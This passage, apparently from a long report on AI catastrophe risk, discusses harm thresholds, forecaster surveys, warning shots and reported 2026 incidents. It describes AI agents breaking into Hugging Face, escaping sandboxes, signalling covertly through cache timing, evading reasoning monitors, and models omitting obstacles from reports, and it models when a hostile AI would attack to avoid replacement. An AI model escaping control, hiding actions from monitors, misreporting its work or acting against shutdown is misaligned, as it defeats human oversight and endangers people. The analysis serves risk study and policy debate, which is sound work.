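| Global catastrophe | More than 10 per cent of humanity, now about 820 million people | Modelled famine after a regional nuclear war, 926 million |
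| Collapse of civilisation | Governments, trade and industry fail across most of the world | Modelled famine after a war between the United States and Russia, 5.3 billion |

The last level has no agreed death toll. The Black Death killed perhaps a third or more of Europe's people in the fourteenth century, yet kingdoms and trade survived. A modern society might collapse after losing a much smaller share of its people, because its cities depend on people far away for electricity, fuel and daily food deliveries.

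Experts also use "catastrophic" for very different levels of harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It defined a catastrophic harm as one that, for example, killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or destroyed democratic norms. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of reaching that level by 2030 if companies and governments added no new protections.

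Hurricane Katrina's damage passed the $100 billion mark, but the storm killed fewer than 2,000 people, so the MIT figures don't conflict with much lower estimates of the chance that AI will kill a tenth of humanity.

### Attacks on infrastructure

Criminals and governments can already shut down hospitals, pipelines and parts of electricity grids. A marginally superhuman system could attack many more of these targets at once and keep looking for new weaknesses as engineers repaired the old ones. The 2017 malware NotPetya could not adapt, so a company that had rebuilt its computers and fixed the flaws was safe from it.

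Suppose an AI disables 5 per cent of the working sites in a country's infrastructure each day, and repair crews restore 20 per cent of the broken ones. The number out of service settles where daily losses equal daily repairs:

share out of service = attack rate ÷ (attack rate + repair rate) = 5 ÷ 25 = 20 per cent

If people then stop the AI, repairs at the same rate bring the share of sites out of service below 1 per cent in two weeks. If crews can restore only 2 per cent of broken sites a day, about 71 per cent of all sites are out of service when the attack ends, and getting below 1 per cent takes seven months.

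The damage therefore depends heavily on the speed of repair. An engineer can reinstall software in an hour, but a destroyed high-voltage transformer may take a year or more to replace. The Federation of American Scientists also warns that failures spread between systems, for instance when a power cut disables the communications that repair crews rely on.

The AI could not directly damage equipment it could not reach, such as a hand-operated water pump or a grid with separate controls. Most deaths would come later, from a lack of clean water, heating, medicine and food. A blackout of a few days would probably kill far fewer people than Covid did. A blackout lasting months across several continents could become a global catastrophe, though it would also cut off the electricity and human labour the AI needed.

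### Disease

If an AI releases a disease, the disease can keep spreading after people have deleted every copy of the AI. Stopping the AI late therefore helps less against this kind of attack than against any other.

People can already make biological weapons, but this takes rare expertise, practical laboratory skill and suitable materials. The Federation of American Scientists expects AI to help most with knowledge and planning, while the other obstacles remain. A marginally superhuman system might give a small group better advice than any specialist could at every stage of the work.

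A disease that infected half of the world would have to kill one in five of those infected to reach the 10 per cent threshold. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, a little under 3 per cent of the world's population at the time. An engineered disease could be worse than influenza or Covid, but it would have to be much worse to cause a global catastrophe by infection alone. A less deadly disease might be enough if so many workers fell ill that food and water supplies failed.

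The outbreak would end once immunity and precautions had blocked enough infections. Once people knew the disease was killing a fifth of its victims, they would probably take more care than they did with Covid.

Stopping the AI would still be worthwhile after it had released a disease, because it could no longer release a second one, sabotage vaccine factories or search for communities that had isolated themselves. Billions might die in the worst case, but the survivors would face only the disease and its consequences.

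### War between states

An AI could start a war without weapons of its own if it could persuade governments to use theirs. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. An AI that could break into military networks might create false warnings on purpose and support them with forged messages and leaked documents.

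States can already forge evidence and attack each other's networks. A marginally superhuman system could do both in many places at once and keep its false stories consistent across countries. It might also choose a moment when two governments already expected the worst of each other. The Federation of American Scientists worries that military use of AI will make such deception easier, because officers will have less time to check a warning and may not understand how a computer produced it.

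One sceptical officer or a telephone call between leaders could be enough to prevent a war, but once the fighting has started, exposing the AI might not end it. Both countries would have deaths to avenge and real reasons to fear each other, and leaders who had ordered strikes on false evidence might not want to admit it.

A nuclear war would leave survivors, but most of the deaths could come from hunger in countries that took no part. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate of more than 5 billion deaths, which comes from models of how soot from burning cities would cool the climate and damage crops and fisheries. The first three wars in the table are between India and Pakistan, and the last is between Russia and the United States and its allies.

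| Warheads on cities | Yield of each | Killed by the explosions | Without food after two years | Share of the 6.7 billion people in the model |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 250 | 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 500 | 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 4,400 | 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

On these figures, a regional war using 250 fairly small warheads could cross the threshold for a global catastrophe. The world has almost 50 times that many warheads.

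But the famine figures are based on the assumption that countries stop trading food and give people half of the grain they now feed to livestock. In the same models, there would be enough food for everyone to survive, even after the 500-warhead war, if countries shared food equally, wasted none at home and stopped feeding crops to animals. The number of people who starved would therefore depend heavily on what governments did after the war, and also on the amount of soot, which climate scientists dispute.

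Frightened countries are very unlikely to share equally, and the cold would last about a decade. But people could reduce this harm after stopping the AI if ports, communications and some trust between governments survived.

### How forecasters separate catastrophe from extinction

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts estimated the risk of catastrophe and extinction from all causes by 2100. It defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 per cent of humanity within a five-year period, and counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent and of extinction at 6 per cent, while the median superforecaster put them at 9 and 1 per cent.

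The estimates for separate causes are more useful here because, for each cause, dividing the chance of extinction by the chance of catastrophe shows roughly how likely forecasters thought a catastrophe was to kill almost everyone.

| Forecasters and cause | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 | Extinction as a share of catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Superforecasters, nuclear war | 4% | 0.07% | 2% |
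| Superforecasters, AI | 2.1% | 0.4% | 18% |
| AI experts, AI | 12% | 3% | 25% |

Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe, but that an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely to end in extinction. This makes sense if they imagined an AI that could keep attacking survivors, which nuclear winter cannot do. Both groups still expected most AI catastrophes to leave survivors. Several teams pointed out that reaching everyone would be hard, and one noted that about 2 million people live in the Sahara.

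The ratios are approximate, because dividing one median by another doesn't give any forecaster's view. The estimates are also fragile. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes extinction risks unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The institute asked members of the public about extinction, and their median answer fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million when the question used odds and different examples.

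The tournament ended a month before ChatGPT came out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) has newer estimates, from May and June 2026. If AI progress to 2030 is slow, the median expert gives a 2 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. If progress is rapid, so that AI can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work, the estimate rises to 10 per cent.

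The newer survey's published highlights include no estimate of the chance of extinction. If the 2022 ratios still held, a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe would imply roughly a 2 per cent chance of extinction. The ratios might not hold in the rapid scenario, where AI could do physical work and might need people much less.

Experts think smaller disasters are far more likely than a global catastrophe. In the 2026 survey, they gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and superforecasters gave 70 per cent. Experts put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent, even with rapid AI progress.

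We can't tell from these figures how often people would stop a harmful system, because an AI catastrophe with survivors might be an attack that people defeated, a war in which AI was only a tool, or a takeover by an AI that let some people live. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute, shows how much the choice of outcome matters. It brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 worried about it. The two groups disagreed strongly about the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100. But the sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, of extinction or another severe harm, such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, within the next thousand years.

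### The cost of the emergency response

Measures to stop an AI, such as cutting power to data centres or shutting down the internet, could also kill people. Officials might have to choose such measures before knowing whether the threat was real.

On average, a shutdown saves lives if

chance that the threat is real × lives saved if it is > lives lost to the shutdown

Suppose shutting down a country's data centres would kill 10,000 people, but would save a million if the threat was real. The shutdown would be worthwhile if the chance of a real threat was above 1 per cent. But a government that always acted at 1 per cent would, on average, order 99 needless shutdowns for every necessary one, and few governments would stay in power after the first two or three needless ones.

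Officials would probably wait for stronger evidence, which would give the AI more time to copy itself. They could act earlier if they had narrower measures, such as isolating one customer's servers. A broad shutdown will also do more harm as hospitals and power companies come to rely on AI, so a response that is acceptable today may not be in five years.

Covid is only a rough guide to what a global emergency would cost. Its $10 trillion cost includes damage from both the disease and the restrictions, which economists cannot cleanly separate. Much of the spending also protected people from poverty. Unlike the response to Covid, a response to rogue AI might require switching off the computers that people would use to organise relief.

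An emergency response can also start a new conflict. The Federation of American Scientists warns that leaders who act to be "better safe than sorry" may provoke the escalation they fear. A government that suddenly isolates its networks and puts its forces on alert may appear to be preparing to attack.

### Emergency powers that outlast the emergency

A government fighting a rogue AI might take control of data centres, monitor private computers and decide who may use advanced models. Some of these powers would be reasonable during an attack, and governments already have a few of them. In June 2026, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes, the US government used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models.

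Emergency powers used to search for the AI could be hard to give up. Nobody could prove that the last copy was gone, so a government could always argue that it had to keep searching. France kept a state of emergency for almost two years after the Paris attacks of November 2015, then made some of its powers part of ordinary law while the threat of terrorism continued.

AI could also remove a limit on emergency rule. Governments have usually needed thousands of officials, police officers and soldiers to enforce their orders, and those people could refuse. A government with exclusive access to powerful AI might need far fewer of them, so it could stay in power even if most of the country wanted it to leave.

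The MIT survey offers some support for this worry. Its experts put concentration of power among five risks that would still have more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 after practical precautions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, if AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. Neither survey covered emergency rule, and companies or elected leaders could concentrate power without any AI attack.

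Lawmakers could make emergency powers less dangerous by setting expiry dates before a crisis and requiring a new vote to extend each power. Courts and opposition parties would need access to the evidence, including whatever shows that an AI was really responsible. These checks would slow some decisions, so they should apply mainly to powers that last longer than the first few days.

A permanent dictatorship run by humans would not count as an AI takeover, but people would still have lost much of what they were trying to protect. A small ruling group might also be easier for a later AI to deceive or replace than many independent institutions.

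### Loss of control without an attack

People might also lose control of the world to AI without any attack, as Christiano described in *What failure looks like* (2019). AI systems are easiest to train on measurable goals, which often differ from what people want. For example, a police force might use AI to reduce reported crime, and the system might find that discouraging reports works better than preventing crime. Reported crime would then fall each year while people became less safe.

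If the same thing happened in companies, government and the news, people would find it increasingly hard to see what was going wrong or to change it. Because each system would be doing roughly what its owners had asked, investigators would find no rogue copy to delete. Turning off any one system might make its owner less competitive without changing the overall direction.

Christiano's second scenario ends in a crisis. Some AI systems learn to seek influence and behave well to gain it. People come to depend on these systems and can no longer run essential services without them. Then a war or a large cyberattack causes many of the systems to fail or turn against people at once.

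A similar problem arises if harms accumulate, as Kasirzadeh hypothesizes. If a society has become so weak that one shock could ruin it permanently, stopping that shock leaves the weakness in place. People might defeat several harmful systems and still be ruined by a later event that they could once have survived.

The strongest reason for optimism is that slow changes leave time to correct them. Voters can replace governments, courts can block automated decisions, and companies can stop using software that harms them. While AI is only marginally superhuman, experts should still be able to do most important work without it and judge whether it does that work well.

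They may not keep that ability. The Federation of American Scientists points out that people who rely on automated systems lose the skills they need to check them, which makes them rely on the systems more. Competition also pushes companies to give up human control. A bank that requires human approval for every decision may lose customers to one that doesn't, even if managers at both banks would prefer to keep people in charge.

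Gradual loss of control is a serious problem for the argument that people could stop a harmful system in time. Slow factory construction and failed attacks give people warning only if an AI has to build something secretly or attack someone. In Christiano's first scenario, people build the factories themselves and willingly hand over each decision. This could still end in a takeover, but there might be no harmful system to stop or clear moment to act.

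Restricting "thwarting" to deliberate attacks and leaving this problem to ordinary politics would keep the idea clear, but people could then thwart every attack and still lose control. A better test would be whether people can still take back each job they have given to AI. A hospital or an electricity company could check this by running without AI for a day, much as it tests its backup generators, and regulators could require longer tests for the most important services.

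Defeating an open attack could make gradual loss of control more likely. If friendly AI systems beat a rogue one that people could not have beaten alone, governments would have a good reason to leave those systems in charge of the networks.

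## Failed attempts: why they might come early and what they change

If a hostile AI system attacked too soon, people would have a chance to stop it and would learn that such systems exist. Researchers call such a failed attack a warning shot. An early warning shot would be the most useful, because the system would still be weak and developers would have more time to act on what they learned.

A hostile system that cannot win has a reason to wait, because a failed attempt would expose it and its developers would probably delete it. People will get early warnings from failed attempts only if some hostile systems misjudge their chances or expect waiting to be even riskier than acting now.

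### The most overconfident system acts first

titotal, the physicist who investigated nanotechnology, built a simple model of misjudgement. A thousand AI systems secretly plan to take over the world. Each needs ten years of preparation to have, say, an 80 per cent chance of winning. None of them knows this, so each makes its own estimate and attacks when that time is up. The estimates are right on average and have a standard deviation of two years, so about two-thirds of them fall between 8 and 12 years.

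Most of these systems would be fairly well prepared if they could keep to their plans, but the most overconfident one attacks first and alerts everybody. This first attack comes after about 3.5 years on average, compared with about 6.9 years when there are only ten systems and about 8.3 when there are three. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the value of the prize.

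titotal thinks even a very capable system would find the estimate hard to make. It would have to predict how governments and billions of people would react to something that had never happened before, and it might need weapons that it could not test without giving itself away. High intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy, and the Nobel prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley became a creationist late in life.

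The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 made a small-scale mistake of this sort. They misjudged how OpenAI would grade them and took enormous risks for information they didn't need. But they were not trying to take over the world, so they are only weak evidence about how carefully a system would plan something that important to it.

The model gives the date of the first attack but not whether it would fail. Suppose a system's chance of winning rose steadily from zero to 80 per cent over the ten years. An attack after 3.5 years would then succeed 28 per cent of the time, which is far too often to be reassuring. If the plan instead depended on something ready only at the end, such as a robot factory, an attack at 3.5 years would almost certainly fail. The physical limits on AI make the second case more plausible for attempts to cause extinction, but a system might need much less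 preparation to cause a global catastrophe.

### When systems make the same mistakes

The thousand systems in titotal's model make their errors independently, but real systems probably wouldn't. Copies of one model have the same parameters, and rival companies train their models on much the same text with similar methods. If these systems misjudge how quickly governments would respond, they will probably all err in the same direction.

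A correlation between the errors, written *ρ*, captures this. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if every system makes exactly the same error. The average time of the first attack is then

first attack = mean estimate − standard deviation × √(1 − *ρ*) × *e*ₙ

where *e*ₙ is the average value of the largest of *n* independent draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.85 for three systems, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand. With titotal's mean of 10 years and standard deviation of 2, the formula gives these results:

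| Hostile systems | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 8.3 years | 8.8 years | 9.5 years |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 7.8 years | 9.0 years |
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | 5.4 years | 7.9 years |

At a correlation of 0.9, the first attack by any of a thousand systems comes after about eight years, roughly when it would come with four independent systems, so the other 996 add almost nothing to the chance of an early warning.

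The outcome could also be worse than the average, because systems whose errors are mostly shared may all overestimate the time they need. At a correlation of 0.9, there is about a one in seven chance that even the first attacker waits the full ten years or longer. With a thousand independent systems, that chance is practically zero.

Nobody has measured this correlation, but copies of one model seem to behave alike. Most agents that had been on the message board for several hours joined the July attack, and nearly all of them ran on the same model. They had also been talking to one another, which can make behaviour even more uniform. A group of hostile systems could persuade its most impatient member to wait or, as happened in July, push a hesitant member to act.

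The number of different models therefore matters much more than the number of copies. titotal would count successive versions as separate systems, and expects thousands of AI systems trained in very different ways to be too chaotic to sustain a conspiracy. It would have been safer to assume that much variety before a few companies came to dominate frontier AI.

The model also assumes that the estimates are right on average. If every system were a little too cautious and the average estimate were 14 years, the first of a thousand independent systems would still attack after about 7.5 years, well before it was ready. If the systems' estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the first attack would come after about 12 years, and there would be no early failure.

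Developers might create this kind of caution by accident. Companies retrain models they catch misbehaving, but they can only catch models that act, so repeated retraining could remove impatience and leave hostility in place. A model that can tell when people are testing it would be especially hard to catch. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's findings that GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. These skills don't make a model hostile, but a hostile model with them would be less likely to expose itself early.

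### Early systems and fast progress

Developers will not release a thousand systems on the same day, so titotal also modelled systems that arrive over five years. The first need ten years of preparation and the last need one. Later systems also estimate their preparation time better, with the standard deviation falling from three years to one. In 10,000 simulations, the median first attack came after 1.7 years, and the median attacker struck 7.6 years too soon. Weak systems had a head start and were the worst at judging their readiness.

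But titotal found conditions in which this protection failed. In one version, titotal spread the releases over 50 years, and the preparation needed fell from 100 years to one while the errors shrank from ten years to a tenth of a year. A well-prepared system won, because even the early systems' overconfident plans took so long that much better systems arrived in the meantime. When titotal cut the initial preparation time to 70 years, an early system again attacked too soon.

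titotal considers this exception unlikely, but rapid progress could produce it on a much shorter timescale. Imagine an early system that wrongly thinks it can win after 3.5 years. If a successor appears two years later and needs only six months, the successor acts first, after two and a half years. A sudden takeoff would remove early failures for the same reason, and a gradual one could still remove many of them if each generation needed far less preparation than the last.

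### Fear of being replaced

A system might attack early even if it judged its chances perfectly. It may expect to lose its opportunity, because its developers will replace it, investigators will discover it, or a rival AI with other aims will get there first. Such a system does better by attacking now if

chance of winning now > chance of winning later × chance of still being able to act later

A system might have a 10 per cent chance of winning today and an 80 per cent chance in three years. If it has an even chance of being replaced each year, it has only a one in eight chance of surviving that long, so waiting also gives it a 10 per cent chance of winning overall. If replacement were any more likely, attacking immediately would be the better choice.

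Companies replace their models much faster than that. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than two months after it held back GPT-6.1. A hostile model in commercial use might have only months before customers moved to its successor and the older model lost most of its access to the world.

One attack could also set off others. Systems that had been waiting to attack would expect governments to tighten security, and some might decide to act before their chances got worse. titotal imagines several dozen apparently well-behaved systems going rogue on the same day, after news breaks of a single failed plot. This would expose many hostile systems, but people would have to fight them all at once.

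The prospect of replacement gives a system less reason to act early if it expects its successor to have similar aims. It could then leave the successor to act, or it might help train the successor and try to pass on its aims. But it could not be sure of succeeding, since people now face the same problem in giving a more capable system the aims they intend. Companies also tend to keep the parameters of old models, so a system might see some chance of being run again after it is replaced.

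A system could also wait for people to hand over control voluntarily, and an attack might stop them from doing so. The risk of being replaced would have to be high to outweigh this reason to wait.

Some warnings would come from people misusing AI rather than from hostile AI. Far more people want to rob a bank or seize a small country than want to rule the world, and these smaller goals are easier, so criminals and would-be dictators should achieve some of them with AI before anything can threaten all of humanity. Accidents could also cause alarm. A military drone might mistake civilians for soldiers, and titotal doubts that the public would care much whether it had a hostile aim.

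### What people learn from a failure

titotal expects people to react strongly to a deadly AI failure. The Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986 slowed the growth of nuclear power for decades, although it killed fewer people directly than many imagine. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people, and airline passengers were still taking off their shoes at security checks twenty years later. If AI systems repeatedly tried to conquer the world, titotal finds it absurd to think that people would simply carry on developing them.

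Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are much less hopeful in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a system capable of killing everyone wouldn't make the clumsy mistakes that let people shut it down in time. Any disaster people survived would therefore come from a much weaker AI, and people might not connect it with the danger from a stronger one.

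They give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies could respond that the real danger was AI in the wrong hands, and that they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, the companies could argue that a smarter one would have noticed. Each reply could sound sensible and still speed up development of the systems that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most.

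They also expect people to get used to warnings. AI models have already lied, blackmailed and tried to escape in laboratory tests, and the public has mostly ignored it. If the next model tries a little harder, people will find the news familiar. Danger also does not grow in proportion to ability, so an AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not do a tenth of the damage.

Even people who take a failure seriously may learn little from it if they don't understand the system that failed. In January 1967 a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 during a rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes, including worn wiring near a leaking coolant pipe and a cabin full of pure oxygen, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares write that when an AI model misbehaves, its developers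 retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out what went wrong inside.

Past disasters give some support to both sides. The airport rule about removing shoes followed a failed attack in December 2001, when a passenger tried to light explosives hidden in his shoes during a flight. Nobody died, yet the rules changed, so titotal is right that a failed attempt can provoke a lasting response. But the rule dealt with one method of attack, and the next attacker could choose a different one.

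The United States also responded to 11 September by invading Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that some American officials already wanted to topple the Iraqi government and used the opportunity. They think campaigners could similarly use a small AI disaster to win a ban on superintelligence, but only if people in many governments had already prepared for it. Otherwise, they expect something more like the aftermath of Covid. The pandemic killed millions and scientists seriously debated whether a laboratory accident had caused it, yet laboratories continued research on making viruses more dangerous.

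A warning can also make people go faster. When the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, the United States responded by greatly increasing spending on science and education, and the space race followed. An AI failure that politicians blamed on China could have the same effect. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, which suggests as much.

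Yudkowsky and Soares have a strong political argument, because a frightened public can easily support the wrong measure. Their technical argument is weaker in a gradual takeoff, because it depends on a large gap between the AI that fails and the AI that could win. If the next system is only slightly more capable than the last, a locked-down network or a better monitor that would have stopped the last one will probably hinder the next one too. But the gap can widen quickly if people treat each small success as proof that they can safely continue.

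### Survival over repeated attempts

Surviving one attack says little about the next. The chance of surviving a whole series is the product of the chances of surviving each attempt:

chance of survival = (1 − *r*₁) × (1 − *r*₂) × … × (1 − *r*ₙ)

where *r*₁ is the risk that the first attempt causes an irreversible disaster, *r*₂ the risk from the second, and so on.

In the first column below, the risk starts at only 0.1 per cent but doubles with each attempt because AI improves faster than people's defences. In the second, it starts at 10 per cent, and people learn enough from each failed attempt to halve it.

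| Attempts survived | Risk starts at 0.1% and doubles | Risk starts at 10% and halves |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 99.9% | 90% |
| 5 | 97% | 82% |
| 7 | 88% | 81% |
| 8 | 77% | 81% |
| 10 | 28% | 81% |

After ten attempts, the people who learn (second column) have about an 81 per cent chance of having survived, compared with 28 per cent for those who started with a hundredth of the risk (first column). If the pattern continued, the eleventh attempt would be certain to destroy the people in the first column, while those who learn would still have about an 81 per cent chance of surviving every attempt, however many followed.

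The difference would be hard to see at the time. The people whose risk is doubling have the better record for the first seven attempts, and after five they could reasonably cite their success as evidence that the danger had been exaggerated. Surviving a run of attacks is therefore poor evidence of safety unless people also know whether each attack came closer to succeeding than the last.

For the risk to fall from one attempt to the next, people have to learn faster than the attackers improve. If stronger AI alone would double the risk between attempts, people have to remove more than half of the doubled risk in that time. This would be much easier with several years between attempts than with several weeks. The calculation also assumes that people face all ten attempts. A government that banned further development after the third would avoid the later ones, which is why titotal cares so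 much about the public reaction.

### What OpenAI changed after the break-ins

OpenAI took the attack on Hugging Face far more seriously than its own earlier alerts. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the company halted some training for two weeks. In mid-August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error, but smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI acknowledges that meeting its new security standards brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

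OpenAI stopped again in September, after finding on the 20th that a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Staff had let a test continue after the alert in June, but this time the company stopped both training and internal use of its most capable models. It restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

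During the pause, OpenAI ordered teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes one experiment in which agents in separate environments, with no network connection or shared files, exchanged information by measuring tiny differences in how quickly a processor's memory cache responded. OpenAI says it repaired the flaws it found. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and gives them stored copies of web pages to practice on.

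Yudkowsky and Soares had doubted that AI companies could learn from failures in this way. In early July OpenAI repaired only the service its agents had broken into, but in September it searched its whole research network for similar weaknesses and removed something the agents had used repeatedly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the company reviewed its models' past activity and told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions linked to its agents.

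These measures make escape harder, but they do not explain why the agents keep trying. Yudkowsky and Soares compare that lack of explanation unfavourably with Apollo 1. Outsiders also cannot yet confirm how well the repairs work. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research disclosed several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems that they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

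In late September, OpenAI also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg reports that it did so because the model was not good enough at staying within what users had authorised or at telling them what kind of work it had done. Few people would have predicted a year earlier that a company under heavy commercial pressure would shelve a model over its behaviour.

The replacement for the scrapped version is less encouraging. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026) reports that in two of OpenAI's tests, GPT-6.2 Astra and a smaller model failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Because the comparison was with GPT-6 Astra, the new models may still be better than the version OpenAI scrapped, but honest reporting was one of the two problems that led OpenAI to scrap it. The company published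 the finding, added instructions to its programming tool that reduced the omissions, and released the models while it continued to investigate.

GPT-6.2 Astra is also more dangerous if people misuse it or if it misbehaves. OpenAI rated its cyber ability "critical" and released it with stricter safeguards. It is the first model OpenAI has released publicly with a "high" rating for self-improvement. OpenAI describes that level as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a very capable assistant engineer.

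Within about four months of the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI had much better security and a more capable model on sale. In terms of the repeated-attempt calculation, people had learned something and the attackers had improved, but nobody can measure which change was larger. The pauses gained little time, because together they lasted 25 days and stopped only part of one company's work. If the length of cyber tasks that AI can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, 25 days is less than a fifth of the time needed for one doubling.

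OpenAI now expects AI models to do most of its security work soon, including defence against other models. This is close to the lesson Yudkowsky and Soares predicted companies would draw, that the answer to a failure of AI is better AI. The lesson could be correct, since people may be too slow to defend large networks alone, but it is also the most convenient one for a company that sells AI. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is also devoting more computing power to understanding how its systems reason and act, which might eventually address the causes of such failures.

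### What governments did

The main American response was a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap* describes a one-page document that asks each company for internal controls, a safety team, independent audits or evaluations, and a board committee to check that problems are fixed. It creates no legal duties. President Trump also signed an order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it places no obligations on companies.

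Voluntary commitments can have some legal effect. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) notes that they can gradually change what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. After an AI accident, a company might find it hard to defend having skipped audits that its competitors accepted. When the accord was signed, Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

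CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year. They are to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will aim to hold their first board reviews by then. The controls are meant to keep models from entering "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which fairly describes what happened at Hugging Face. Auditors could make a real difference if they can see the companies' records and publish what they find, but a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty.

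Trump has refused to go further and slow AI down. The Associated Press reported in September that he had vowed never to "stifle" it, even as leading executives urged caution. His government did agree with China that month to begin a dialogue on superintelligence and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could save time in an attack like the one in RAND's exercise, but it does not restrict what either country builds.

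Governments already had a proposal for a stronger response. In July, the AI Futures Project had called for the United States and China to agree on a slowdown that each could verify. According to Axios, the group knew that its proposal faced a gridlocked Congress and tension between the two countries. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a crisis helps only if people have prepared to use it. The events of 2026 suggest that having a plan is not enough unless someone in power also wants to carry it out.

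American states have been more willing to regulate AI, but most of what they did in 2026 cannot have been a reaction to the break-ins. By early May, Connecticut's legislature had passed a broad AI law and an industry group had asked the governor to veto it. He signed it anyway, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports. In May, by contrast, Colorado replaced its 2024 law with one based on giving notice. A privacy group quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) said the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

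A Utah bill would have required the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. In February, the White House wrote to the state senate that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill died there. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting state senator with 69.5 per cent of the vote. He plans to reintroduce the bill.

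The clearest change after July was in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, would have stopped states from creating new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November, one of its two sponsors published a revised outline that would let stricter state laws survive. Between those dates, voters gave Democrats control of both houses. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The question combined the two subjects, so the answers don't distinguish voters who were angry about electricity bills from those who feared rogue AI.

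Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December. Fiefia objects to a separate proposal in Congress to freeze state AI laws for three years, because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

So far, governments have behaved much as Yudkowsky and Soares expected, while OpenAI has learned more than they expected about containing its models. But the events of 2026 are a weak test of titotal's prediction, which was about AI systems that deliberately killed people or tried to take over. Chernobyl and 11 September were disasters that everyone could see, whereas the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody and most people never noticed any effect. The modest response to it does not show that people would ignore a deadly event.

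If a deadly failure came in 2027, the United States would have a new Congress that has promised to investigate AI companies, and possibly the first independent auditors inside those companies. But the president has promised not to slow AI, and the companies could readily argue that the solution is a better model.
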